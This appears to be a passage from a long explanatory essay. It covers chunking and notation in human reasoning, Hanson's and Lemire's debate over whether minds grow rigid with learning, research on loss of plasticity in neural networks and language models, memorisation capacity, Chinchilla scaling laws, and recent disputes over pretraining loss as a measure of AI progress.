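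### What chunking and notation get round

People routinely handle far more than four things by chunking, or combining several items into one familiar unit. In 1980 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who could at first repeat about seven random digits. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile.

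His working memory does not seem to have grown. He still divided the digits into groups of three or four, and when the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. Practice had given him a large store of running times in long-term memory, which helped him only with numbers.

People can chunk relations too, but they then can't reason about the relations inside the chunk. In Halford's example, speed combines distance and time into one variable. A student who treats speed as a single variable has capacity left to relate it to something else, such as the force on a car, but can't see how speed depends on distance and time without unpacking it. Chunking lets people think about more variables overall, but not about more of the relations between them at once.

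Writing helps in a different way, by letting people divide a problem into small steps and store the results. People can do Halford's task this way. Five variables with two values each have 32 combinations, so the graph contains 32 numbers. Subtracting each number for cold coffee from its partner for hot coffee leaves 16 differences. Subtracting the summer differences from the winter ones leaves eight. Three more rounds leave a single number, which shows whether all five variables interact and in which direction.

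| Variables | Numbers in the graph | Subtractions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

Anyone who can subtract can analyse ten variables, given enough patience, because each step involves only two numbers and their difference. Similarly, proofs show that a fixed network can compute much more if it can write notes. The limit of four applies to each step and sets no fixed limit on how many steps can be chained together.

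But someone has to know which subtractions to do. Textbooks give the method for interactions. For an unsolved problem, a person has to work out how to divide it up, and may have to notice how several things fit together before knowing what to write down. If a problem can't be divided into steps that each relate four things or fewer, notes won't make it easier to grasp. Nobody has shown that an important problem of this kind exists, and people would have trouble recognising one.

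Even when the method works, a person may do all 31 subtractions and follow every step without understanding the result, as with Yudkowsky's Carol.

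## Whether minds become rigid as they learn

A brain with plenty of free storage and wiring flexible enough for new skills could still become worse at learning because of what it has already learned. The economist Robin Hanson thinks something like this happens to most complicated things that adapt, including animals, companies and computer programs. In *Why Does Software Rot?* (2016), he writes that systems that adapt to one context tend to get "more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts".

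Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies this to brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular brains, detailed enough to think as those brains do. Emulations need not wear out from bodily ageing, but Hanson still expects them to grow inflexible with experience, lose out to younger ones, and retire within "a subjective few centuries", meaning centuries as the emulation experiences them. He has given a shorter estimate in interviews. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), a useful career lasts perhaps one subjective century. Hanson gave the same figure on The Jim Rutt Show for emulations that run a thousand times faster than people, so a whole career would take about five weeks of ordinary time. In a later essay, *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he describes the few centuries as a guess.

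### The argument from old software

Hanson worked as a programmer for nine years, and software is his best evidence. Programmers try to build large systems from separate parts so that they can change one without changing the others. If an online shop starts selling in a second currency, its programmers have to change the price display, the tax calculation and the refunds. These parts now have to handle currencies consistently, so the next change to one will probably require changes to the others.

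In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explained that such links accumulate until people find it easier to throw the program away and start again, even though the old file hasn't decayed at all. He thinks learning probably does the same to a brain by adding more and more interconnections. His co-host, the philosopher Agnes Callard, asked why programmers don't avoid tying the parts together when they make changes. Hanson said this was a deep question that he couldn't answer well, but that anyone who writes a lot of software sees the links accumulate.

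The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), citing the operating system Linux. Its core began as a tool for one type of personal computer. More than 14,000 programmers have since contributed to it, and it has grown to over 20 million lines of code, yet Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He credits modularity and abstraction. If a phone loses its sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, and the programmer can ignore the rest of the code. The program that plays a song doesn't need to deal with the sound chip at all. Lemire thinks brains work in a similar way, since a stroke can blind someone without affecting their ability to walk.

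Lemire also proposed a test. If updates make software age, heavily developed programs should become rigid sooner than rarely modified ones. He believes the opposite is true, but neither he nor Hanson offers measurements. His examples are also programs that survived competition. He says that hundreds of software libraries may compete to do one task, and that only the best keep receiving updates. Linux therefore shows that a program can stay flexible through decades of changes, but not how often this happens.

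Hanson answered in 2016 by separating content, the part of a system that people can change without disturbing the rest, from architecture, which is everything else. Architecture in this sense is broader than a mind's fixed plan. In a brain, it could include habits of thought that took decades to form. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. On this account, Linux has lasted because its architecture still suits what people use it for. But this answer makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any program that ages well can count as one whose architecture happened to suit its task.

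One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that a system can be hard to adapt for two reasons. Years of additions may have damaged its design, or the design may never have suited the new task. Only the first is a kind of ageing, because a new copy of an unsuitable design would be just as unsuitable. The difference matters for emulations, since Hanson expects new scans of young humans to replace the old ones. The new scans would help if experience had made the old emulations rigid, but they would be no better at a job that human brains can't do well at any age.

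Hanson has found one clear exception to the pattern. Species that can live in many environments seem to keep their ability to adapt over very long periods. If every species lost that ability at a similar rate, life would have become steadily worse at coping with change and eventually died out. He suspects that evolution has no easy way to prevent this decay, and that preventing it has continued to require large sacrifices.

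Lemire has also moved somewhat closer to Hanson's view. *The courage to face what we do not understand* (Lemire, 2015) describes a "cognitive rigidity" that could affect people, companies and artificial intelligence. A machine that has trained for years on one task may reach a point where any small change makes it worse, so it stops learning, and a newcomer with different assumptions overtakes it. But Lemire doesn't think any law makes this unavoidable.

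Other readers thought that Hanson's explanation was unnecessary, because damage to cells could account for ageing minds. Muscle and liver cells also deteriorate with age, although their tasks never change. These readers added that a neural network, unlike an ordinary program, usually still works after a small change, in its case to its weights, so it can move gradually from an old task to a new one. Hanson replied that networks also have some architecture, and doubted that they would do any better with really complex systems.

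In a similar exchange on a mailing list, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that brains organise themselves from a small number of principles, so an emulation could keep its important memories and discard the clutter. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, answered that nobody knows whether brains are any more modular than typical software, or whether they run on only a few principles. That seems fair, but it counts equally against his own comparison between brains and software.

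### What gets harder with age

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Fluid abilities tend to peak early and crystallised ones late. *Older adults’ recognition of medical terminology in hospital noise* cites a 2015 paper by Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine, among others, as evidence that memory, speed, reasoning and attention peak in the 20s, 30s or 40s. Vocabulary peaks in the 50s or 60s.

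Two other studies give more precise estimates. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* estimates the peaks for executive function (planning and self-control), episodic memory (memory for events) and working memory. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* compares age groups on the latest edition of a widely used adult intelligence test.

| Ability | Age at peak |
|---|---|
| Processing speed | 20–24, the youngest group compared |
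| Executive function | 22 |
| Episodic memory | 28 |
| Working memory | 34 |
| Verbal comprehension | 45–54 |

These ages are uncertain. *Memory-related default–executive coupling across the lifespan* also finds that memory starts to decline at around 30. But *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pools data on 14,389 adults, finds clear evidence of memory decline only after 50, although other abilities begin to drop in the early 30s. The ages also seem to depend on schooling. In *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?*, performance peaked at 17 among people who had finished only high school and at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree, close to the usual ages of graduation. This may be because people do best on such tests while they are still in the habit of learning.

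Even vocabulary grows more slowly with age. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* estimates that people know about 22,000 of the words at 18 and more than 28,000 at 75. The differences between age groups imply that people gain roughly 1,500 words between the ages of 20 and 30, 700 between 40 and 50, and 250 between 60 and 70. The slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that older people learn words less easily, because the words they still don't know are mostly rare.

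Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued that a lifetime of learning could itself explain why older people do worse on many tests, because they have more knowledge to search through (*The myth of cognitive decline*, 2014). The evidence comes from computer models that kept acquiring knowledge. *Countering the idea of inevitable age-related cognitive decline* (2014) explains that the simulations included no loss of processing power, so any change in the models' performance was due to learning. The models still reproduced the typical pattern of adult test results, including the wider spread of scores among older people.

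Patrick Rabbitt, a psychologist who studied ageing for decades, objected that the model leaves out forgetting, so its store of knowledge can only grow (quoted in *Hot Topic*, 2014). He preferred Homer Simpson's theory that every new fact pushes out an old one. If that were true, the store would fill up and the slowing would stop. *The myth of cognitive decline with aging?* (2014) accepts the argument for tasks such as recalling words, but not for visual attention or processing speed.

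Even for words the evidence is mixed. *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?* cites a study in which older adults were better than younger ones at recognising words while doing something else, and another that found no decline with age in how efficiently people access long-term memory. A bigger store also needn't be much slower to search. If words behaved like the pictures in Standing's experiments, a vocabulary of 28,000 words would take only about 2 percent longer to search than one of 22,000. (People accumulate far more than words, of course, so this is a very rough check.)

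A mind can become slower to recall things without becoming rigid, just as a librarian may need longer to find a book in a larger library and still have no trouble adding new ones. The closest human evidence for the rigidity Hanson has in mind comes from *Prediction in the Aging Brain*, which reports that older adults have more trouble unlearning recent associations that no longer apply. This difficulty is at least partly separate from slower processing and weaker working memory.

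But those older adults also had older brain cells, and they may have had less reason to adapt. Lemire points out that someone who can already make a living has little to gain from new skills. People age as they gain experience, so it is very hard to tell from people alone whether age or experience makes a mind rigid.

### Networks that stop learning

Researchers can use artificial networks to separate the effects of learning from those of aging, because the networks' units and connections don't wear out. If a network becomes worse at learning, its training must be responsible.

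In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of similar tasks based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 kinds of picture form about half a million pairs, so the researchers could keep adding tasks without making them harder. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 small images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except for the connections to its two output units, which the researchers reset each time.

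On early tasks, networks got up to 88 percent of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which can do little more than add up the pixels with different weights. With some training settings they were worse. The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs and found the same pattern with many other network designs and training methods.

They then tried a harder problem with a larger network of 18 layers. It learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. After each step, the researchers compared it with a new network of the same design, trained from scratch on the same kinds of object. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds the original network fell behind. At 100 kinds, its accuracy was 5 percent lower than the new network's.

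Making networks larger reduced their loss of plasticity but didn't prevent it. Researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each task. Networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 lost some.

The most dramatic result came from a network that controlled the joints of a simulated ant and earned rewards for walking forwards. In a run of 50 million time steps, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse. After 20 million it was failing every attempt. Even though the floor stayed the same throughout, the ant's own behaviour kept changing what the network had to learn from. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, mentions a related effect that other researchers found and named "primacy bias", in which what a network learns early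 in this kind of training can harm what it learns later.

### What goes wrong inside

Dohare and colleagues found three changes in networks that had lost plasticity. One was that many units had become dormant, or almost never active. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the total is negative for every example, slightly changing the unit's weights doesn't affect its output, so the training method doesn't adjust them and the unit stays dormant.

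Weights also tended to grow. A correction of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth, so the same correction has far less effect on a network with large weights. The active units became more alike as well. Two units that always respond in the same way provide only one feature, which leaves the network with fewer different features to combine when it learns a new task.

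These are changes in a network's state, while its architecture stays the same. A new network with the same architecture learns the later tasks easily, so the changes don't show that the architecture can't learn them.

A network's architecture affects how easily it loses plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that purely linear networks don't lose plasticity, however many layers they have. But these networks can represent only straight-line relationships, so they can't learn how the area of a square depends on the length of its side. The features that let a network learn more complicated relationships seem to be connected with its tendency to stop learning.

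### Resetting the units that do least

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a network should change to reduce its errors. A network starts with small random weights, which give its units a variety of features. Training gradually reduces that variety, and continual backpropagation keeps adding a little more.

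At each update, the algorithm scores how much every unit contributes to the next layer:

contribution = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The algorithm keeps a running average of this score. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest average in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit can't disrupt what the network already does. The new unit would immediately have the lowest score, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates, such as 100 or 1,000.

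Continual backpropagation needs to replace very few units. In the last layer of the 18-layer network, it replaced about one of the 512 units every 200 updates. This eliminated the loss of plasticity, and the network finished with 76 percent accuracy across all 100 kinds of object. The algorithm also did best on the ImageNet pairs and, with a slight penalty on large weights, kept the simulated ant improving throughout the 50 million steps.

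Some simpler methods worked too. A penalty on large weights was enough to keep a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. With the ant, though, the penalty made the weights too small for the network to consistently produce good behaviour. Several popular training techniques, including dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Forgetting is a different failure

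Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new abruptly loses what it learned before. A network that has learned to recognise cats and houses and then trains only on buses and stop signs may no longer recognise a cat. It can still be excellent at learning, however, and if it could relearn cats quickly, its plasticity would be intact.

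Preventing forgetting can conflict with preserving the ability to learn. Freezing all of a network's weights prevents forgetting, but the network can then learn nothing new. Resetting the whole network before each task restores its ability to learn but erases what it learned before. The synapse models that combine fast and slow processes are attempts to keep some old memories while still allowing new learning. Dohare and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two problems. In the ImageNet experiment, they never tested the network on old pairs, and in the experiment with 100 kinds of object, they kept training it on the old kinds along with the new.

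Continual backpropagation has not been shown to preserve old knowledge. It scores each unit with a running average that mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. Each ImageNet task took 3,000 updates, so the score mainly measures how useful a unit is for the current task. A unit that was essential for telling cats from houses could score low during a long series of images of buses and stop signs. A mind that renewed itself this way might stay quick to learn but lose the French it hadn't spoken for a year.

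### Language models

Developers of large language models have usually avoided both problems by training a model once and then freezing it. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when developers had a lot of new data, the most common approach was to discard the old network and train another from scratch on all the data. This closely resembles Hanson's prediction that fresh scans will replace old emulations.

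In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested what happens when the training continues. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would still be new to the model at the next test.

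Learning other languages at first helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually, though, every model became slower at it. The two smallest started to get worse straight after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The results fit a formula for the number of language blocks, T, that a model with P parameters can go through before the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P<sup>0.8269</sup>

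Because the exponent is less than 1, a model with ten times as many parameters lasts only 6.7 times as long. Multiplying T by 5 billion gives the number of tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens before decline begins | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

The last row extrapolates to a trillion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as in the largest model tested. The other two rows have some independent support. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jacob Springer and others in which models with a billion parameters became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent loss of adaptability at 2 trillion.

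Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of language weren't necessary for the decline. The largest of the three took longer to lose it. The effect in these experiments is much milder than the ant's collapse, and small enough that differences between languages often hid it. The researchers had to smooth their measurements to find where it began.

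Its cause is also less clear than in the smaller networks. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became dormant. But a model with 12 million kept losing plasticity without a further rise in dormant units, and one with 106 million got worse over a dozen cycles while its average weight shrank. Some of the components that select which earlier words to use focused too narrowly and others too broadly, but this didn't consistently match the decline either. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that attribute the loss of plasticity to the curvature of the error surface that training descends, as well as papers on dormant units.

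Remedies for plasticity loss are less developed for language models. *FIRE* (2026) presents a method of partly reinitialising a network's weights, and reports that it balanced old knowledge and new learning well even in language models with severe plasticity loss. A complete reset did poorly because forgetting the earlier training hurt the model more than the added plasticity helped. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that a stronger penalty on large weights makes a language model more adaptable later, but makes its predictions somewhat worse in initial training. That looks like a modest version of the continual sacrifice that Hanson thinks evolution involves.

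### Rigidity without ageing

Results from networks support Hanson on the point his readers disputed most. Learning alone can make a mind worse at learning, with no damage to its parts, and this happens in networks too. The results give less support to his explanation. He expected a tangle of interconnections to make every change disruptive, but the networks that stopped learning had idle units, oversized weights and too little variety. Those faults can be fixed without untangling what the network has learned.

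Lemire was right that the decline isn't inevitable. Small, regular resets prevented it in several kinds of network, at least for as long as the experiments ran, and took far less computation than retraining from scratch. No one yet knows whether any method that takes so little computation works for the largest models over very long training.

An emulation might not have the same weakness as these networks, because it would copy the brain's own learning rules, and brains don't seem to learn by ordinary backpropagation. The rapid turnover of spines in the hippocampus might also supply some of the variety that artificial networks lose. Both this idea and a retirement age of one century or several are speculative. Someone could test whether emulations become rigid with an experiment modelled on the one with Vietnamese. They could copy an emulation at a subjective age of 25, run one copy for another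 fifty years without simulating bodily ageing, and then compare how quickly the two learn a language that neither has heard before.

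## What larger artificial networks gain

Researchers can test what happens when an artificial network is made ten times larger, which they can't do with a human brain. They build several networks to the same plan but in different sizes, train each from scratch, and compare them. The most thorough comparisons use language models.

### How many bits a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used biographies of up to 20 million invented people to measure the storage capacity of language models. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random and wrote these facts as English sentences. Because the choices were random, the information is easy to count. There were 200 possible birth cities, so each person's birth city carried 7.6 bits, and a whole biography came to about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. They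 used how well a trained model predicted the facts to calculate the least information it must have stored.

The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after only 100 times. With enough training, models of different sizes, shapes and designs all stored close to 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can learn roughly four million biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

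Poor training data can waste much of this capacity. When seven eighths of the text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Labeling the useful passages, much like putting a website's name at the top, raised this to half as much.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed language from the test altogether. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so a string contained 704 bits and no pattern that would help to predict it. They then calculated how far the model's predictions could compress the strings:

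bits memorised = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the model's help

If a model compresses a 704-bit string to 100 bits, it must store the other 604. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most around 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

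The two estimates differ partly because the tasks differ. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English, and the wording of the facts varied during training. Morris and colleagues' models were trained on the same strings repeated without changes, and if there were 36,000 strings, each appeared more than 50,000 times. It isn't clear how much each difference matters. Both figures are lower bounds, because better training might store more in the same parameters, as better learning rules do in a Hopfield network.

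Newer results make the exact number look even less fundamental. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter when networks memorise random labels, but capacity still grows in proportion to size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses that proportionality to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many factual questions they answer correctly. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the width a network needs to memorise a set of facts perfectly grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. That trend can't continue forever unless some other part of the network grows too, because the facts have to be stored somewhere.

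Storage, then, shows no diminishing returns. Twice as many parameters hold about twice as many bits.

### Learning after the memory is full

A full network gains nothing from more random strings, but it can gain from more ordinary text, because passages share grammar, facts and turns of phrase. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, the models memorised small training sets. A model's predictions of new passages got worse as the amount of text approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the text exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns.

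After training on enough text, the models could complete passages from the training set barely more often than passages they had never seen. This is the best evidence so far that a mind with a full memory can keep improving by replacing particulars with rules, which the models did without instruction. A network whose memory is full is therefore in a better position than one that has lost its plasticity.

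Large language models train on far more data than they can hold. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in 2,000 of that data.

### The scaling law

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and their errors are usually measured by the loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in a test. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.3, so a lower loss means better predictions.

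In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because text is partly unpredictable, like the coin tosses that Solomonoff's ideal learner cannot predict. No reader, however intelligent, can be sure that the word after "I really like" will be "chocolate".

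The formula became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built with its help. But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published margins of error were narrow enough to require about 600,000 training runs. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, and rounding in the published paper had made the fit worse. Their corrected version is

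L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

With a trillion training tokens, it gives these values:

| Parameters | Loss due to limited size | Total loss | Gain from tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.70 | – |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.26 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 2.06 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 1.93 | 0.04 |

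The last two rows are well outside the range of the experiments. Each tenfold increase in size gains less than half as much as the one before. An infinitely large network would only get down to 1.90, because it would still have only a trillion tokens to learn from.

If developers divide computing power optimally between network size and data, the corrected formula implies that halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much computing power. The original fit implies about 90 times as much, the figure Fogelson and colleagues gave.

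The height of the floor is uncertain. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82, while a refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives about 1.91. The highest and lowest estimates differ by more than the gain from 10 billion parameters to a trillion. A deeper problem is that every model in the fit was a transformer. If all transformers fail to learn some pattern in the text, the fitted E includes the resulting loss, and a different architecture might get below it.

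### The logarithm and the supply of data

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in computing power and data lowers the loss by less than the last, and the loss can't fall below E. So the formula doesn't quite imply that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power and data, as many people say. With logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase would add about the same amount, with no ceiling.

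The claim is more accurate as a description of test results. On many tests, scores follow an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of computing power rises, and scores on harder tests start rising only at higher levels of computing power. Models then progress through one test after another at a steady pace with repeated tenfold increases. But whether the steps are equal depends on how the tests are spaced by difficulty, the same problem of scale that chess ratings have. Even if the claim is right, ten equal steps would take ten billion times the resources.

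The note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* suggests keeping the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict, which would help people spot a slowdown. But in the ordinary sense, returns to scale in prediction have been diminishing all along, so diminishing returns alone are not a new development.

The essay *Limits to Learning* argues instead that the real limit on intelligence, in brains or any other substrate, is lack of observation. It treats a network's size as how much it thinks and its training data as how much it has observed. It discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human experience at playing go within days. The program could produce virtually unlimited data by playing against itself. In most of life, by contrast, a learner has to try things in the real world and often fail.

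The scaling law partly supports this view. For a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, ten times more data would lower the loss by about 0.05, and ten times more parameters by only 0.02. With a billion parameters and the same data, however, ten times more parameters would lower the loss four times as much as ten times more data. Data are therefore the tighter limit only for a model that is already large. Go is probably not the only exception. Computers can check many answers in mathematics and programming, so models can practise there too, and the recent AI results in mathematics suggest that such practice can extend well beyond games.

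### Small gains in prediction and large gains in ability

A large gain in ability can reduce a model's average loss by only a tiny amount. Suppose a detective novel of 100,000 tokens has ten suspects and names the murderer once, at the end. A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of 2.3 on that name, while one that infers the murderer from the clues has a loss near zero. Averaged over the whole novel, the difference is about 0.00002 per token.

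Small improvements in accuracy per step also make a large difference on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it finishes a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes more than a third of the time.

Tests can make progress look slower than it is. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023. Two years later GPT-4.1 got only 90.2 percent. But around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and scores leveled off because they were already close to that limit.

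ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, left far more room for improvement. It puts a system in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so the system has to explore and plan (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on ARC Prize's standard setup. Nobody could have used the scaling law to predict the rise since March.

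Even gains in prediction haven't shrunk steadily over time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own computer code kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. These losses are far below the Chinchilla floor because they come from a different test, on code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

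In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This doesn't refute the scaling law, because the figures are per year, not per unit of computing power. Raschka would like to see the loss charted against computing power instead of time.

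The speed-up may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then solved the problem, which let it apply two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

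### Size, training and longer reasoning

The loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Many models also learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Some of OpenAI's models make it possible to compare these contributions. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives their losses along with their scores on a capability index that the AI company Anthropic uses:

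| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. These commercial models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is much less clean than an experiment that varies only size.

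Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in downloadable reasoning models came from better prediction. He took 19 models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters and predicted each one's score on a general capability index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. About half of the progress (35 to 75 percent, allowing for error) therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

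Reasoning is harder to separate from the training that teaches it. OpenAI says that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower the loss, so the loss doesn't capture any benefit from it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while two capability indexes did not. The hypothesis would fit the theorems on what transformers gain from writing notes.

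The software around a model also affects its score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the same GPT-6 Astra network scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's. The same switch raised its successor's score from 70.3 percent to 100. A low score can therefore reflect the conditions of the test more than the limits of the network. The same can be true of animals, such as the monkeys that failed to learn a new cursor mapping in an afternoon.

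New training methods may give only a temporary boost. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on a capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, and its progress then continued at a roughly steady, faster rate. If both were adopting the same method, the two speedups would reflect a single improvement rather than continuing acceleration.

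### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to propose that AI companies use perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, as a shared measure of progress, and that they agree on limits none would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects the next major abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70.

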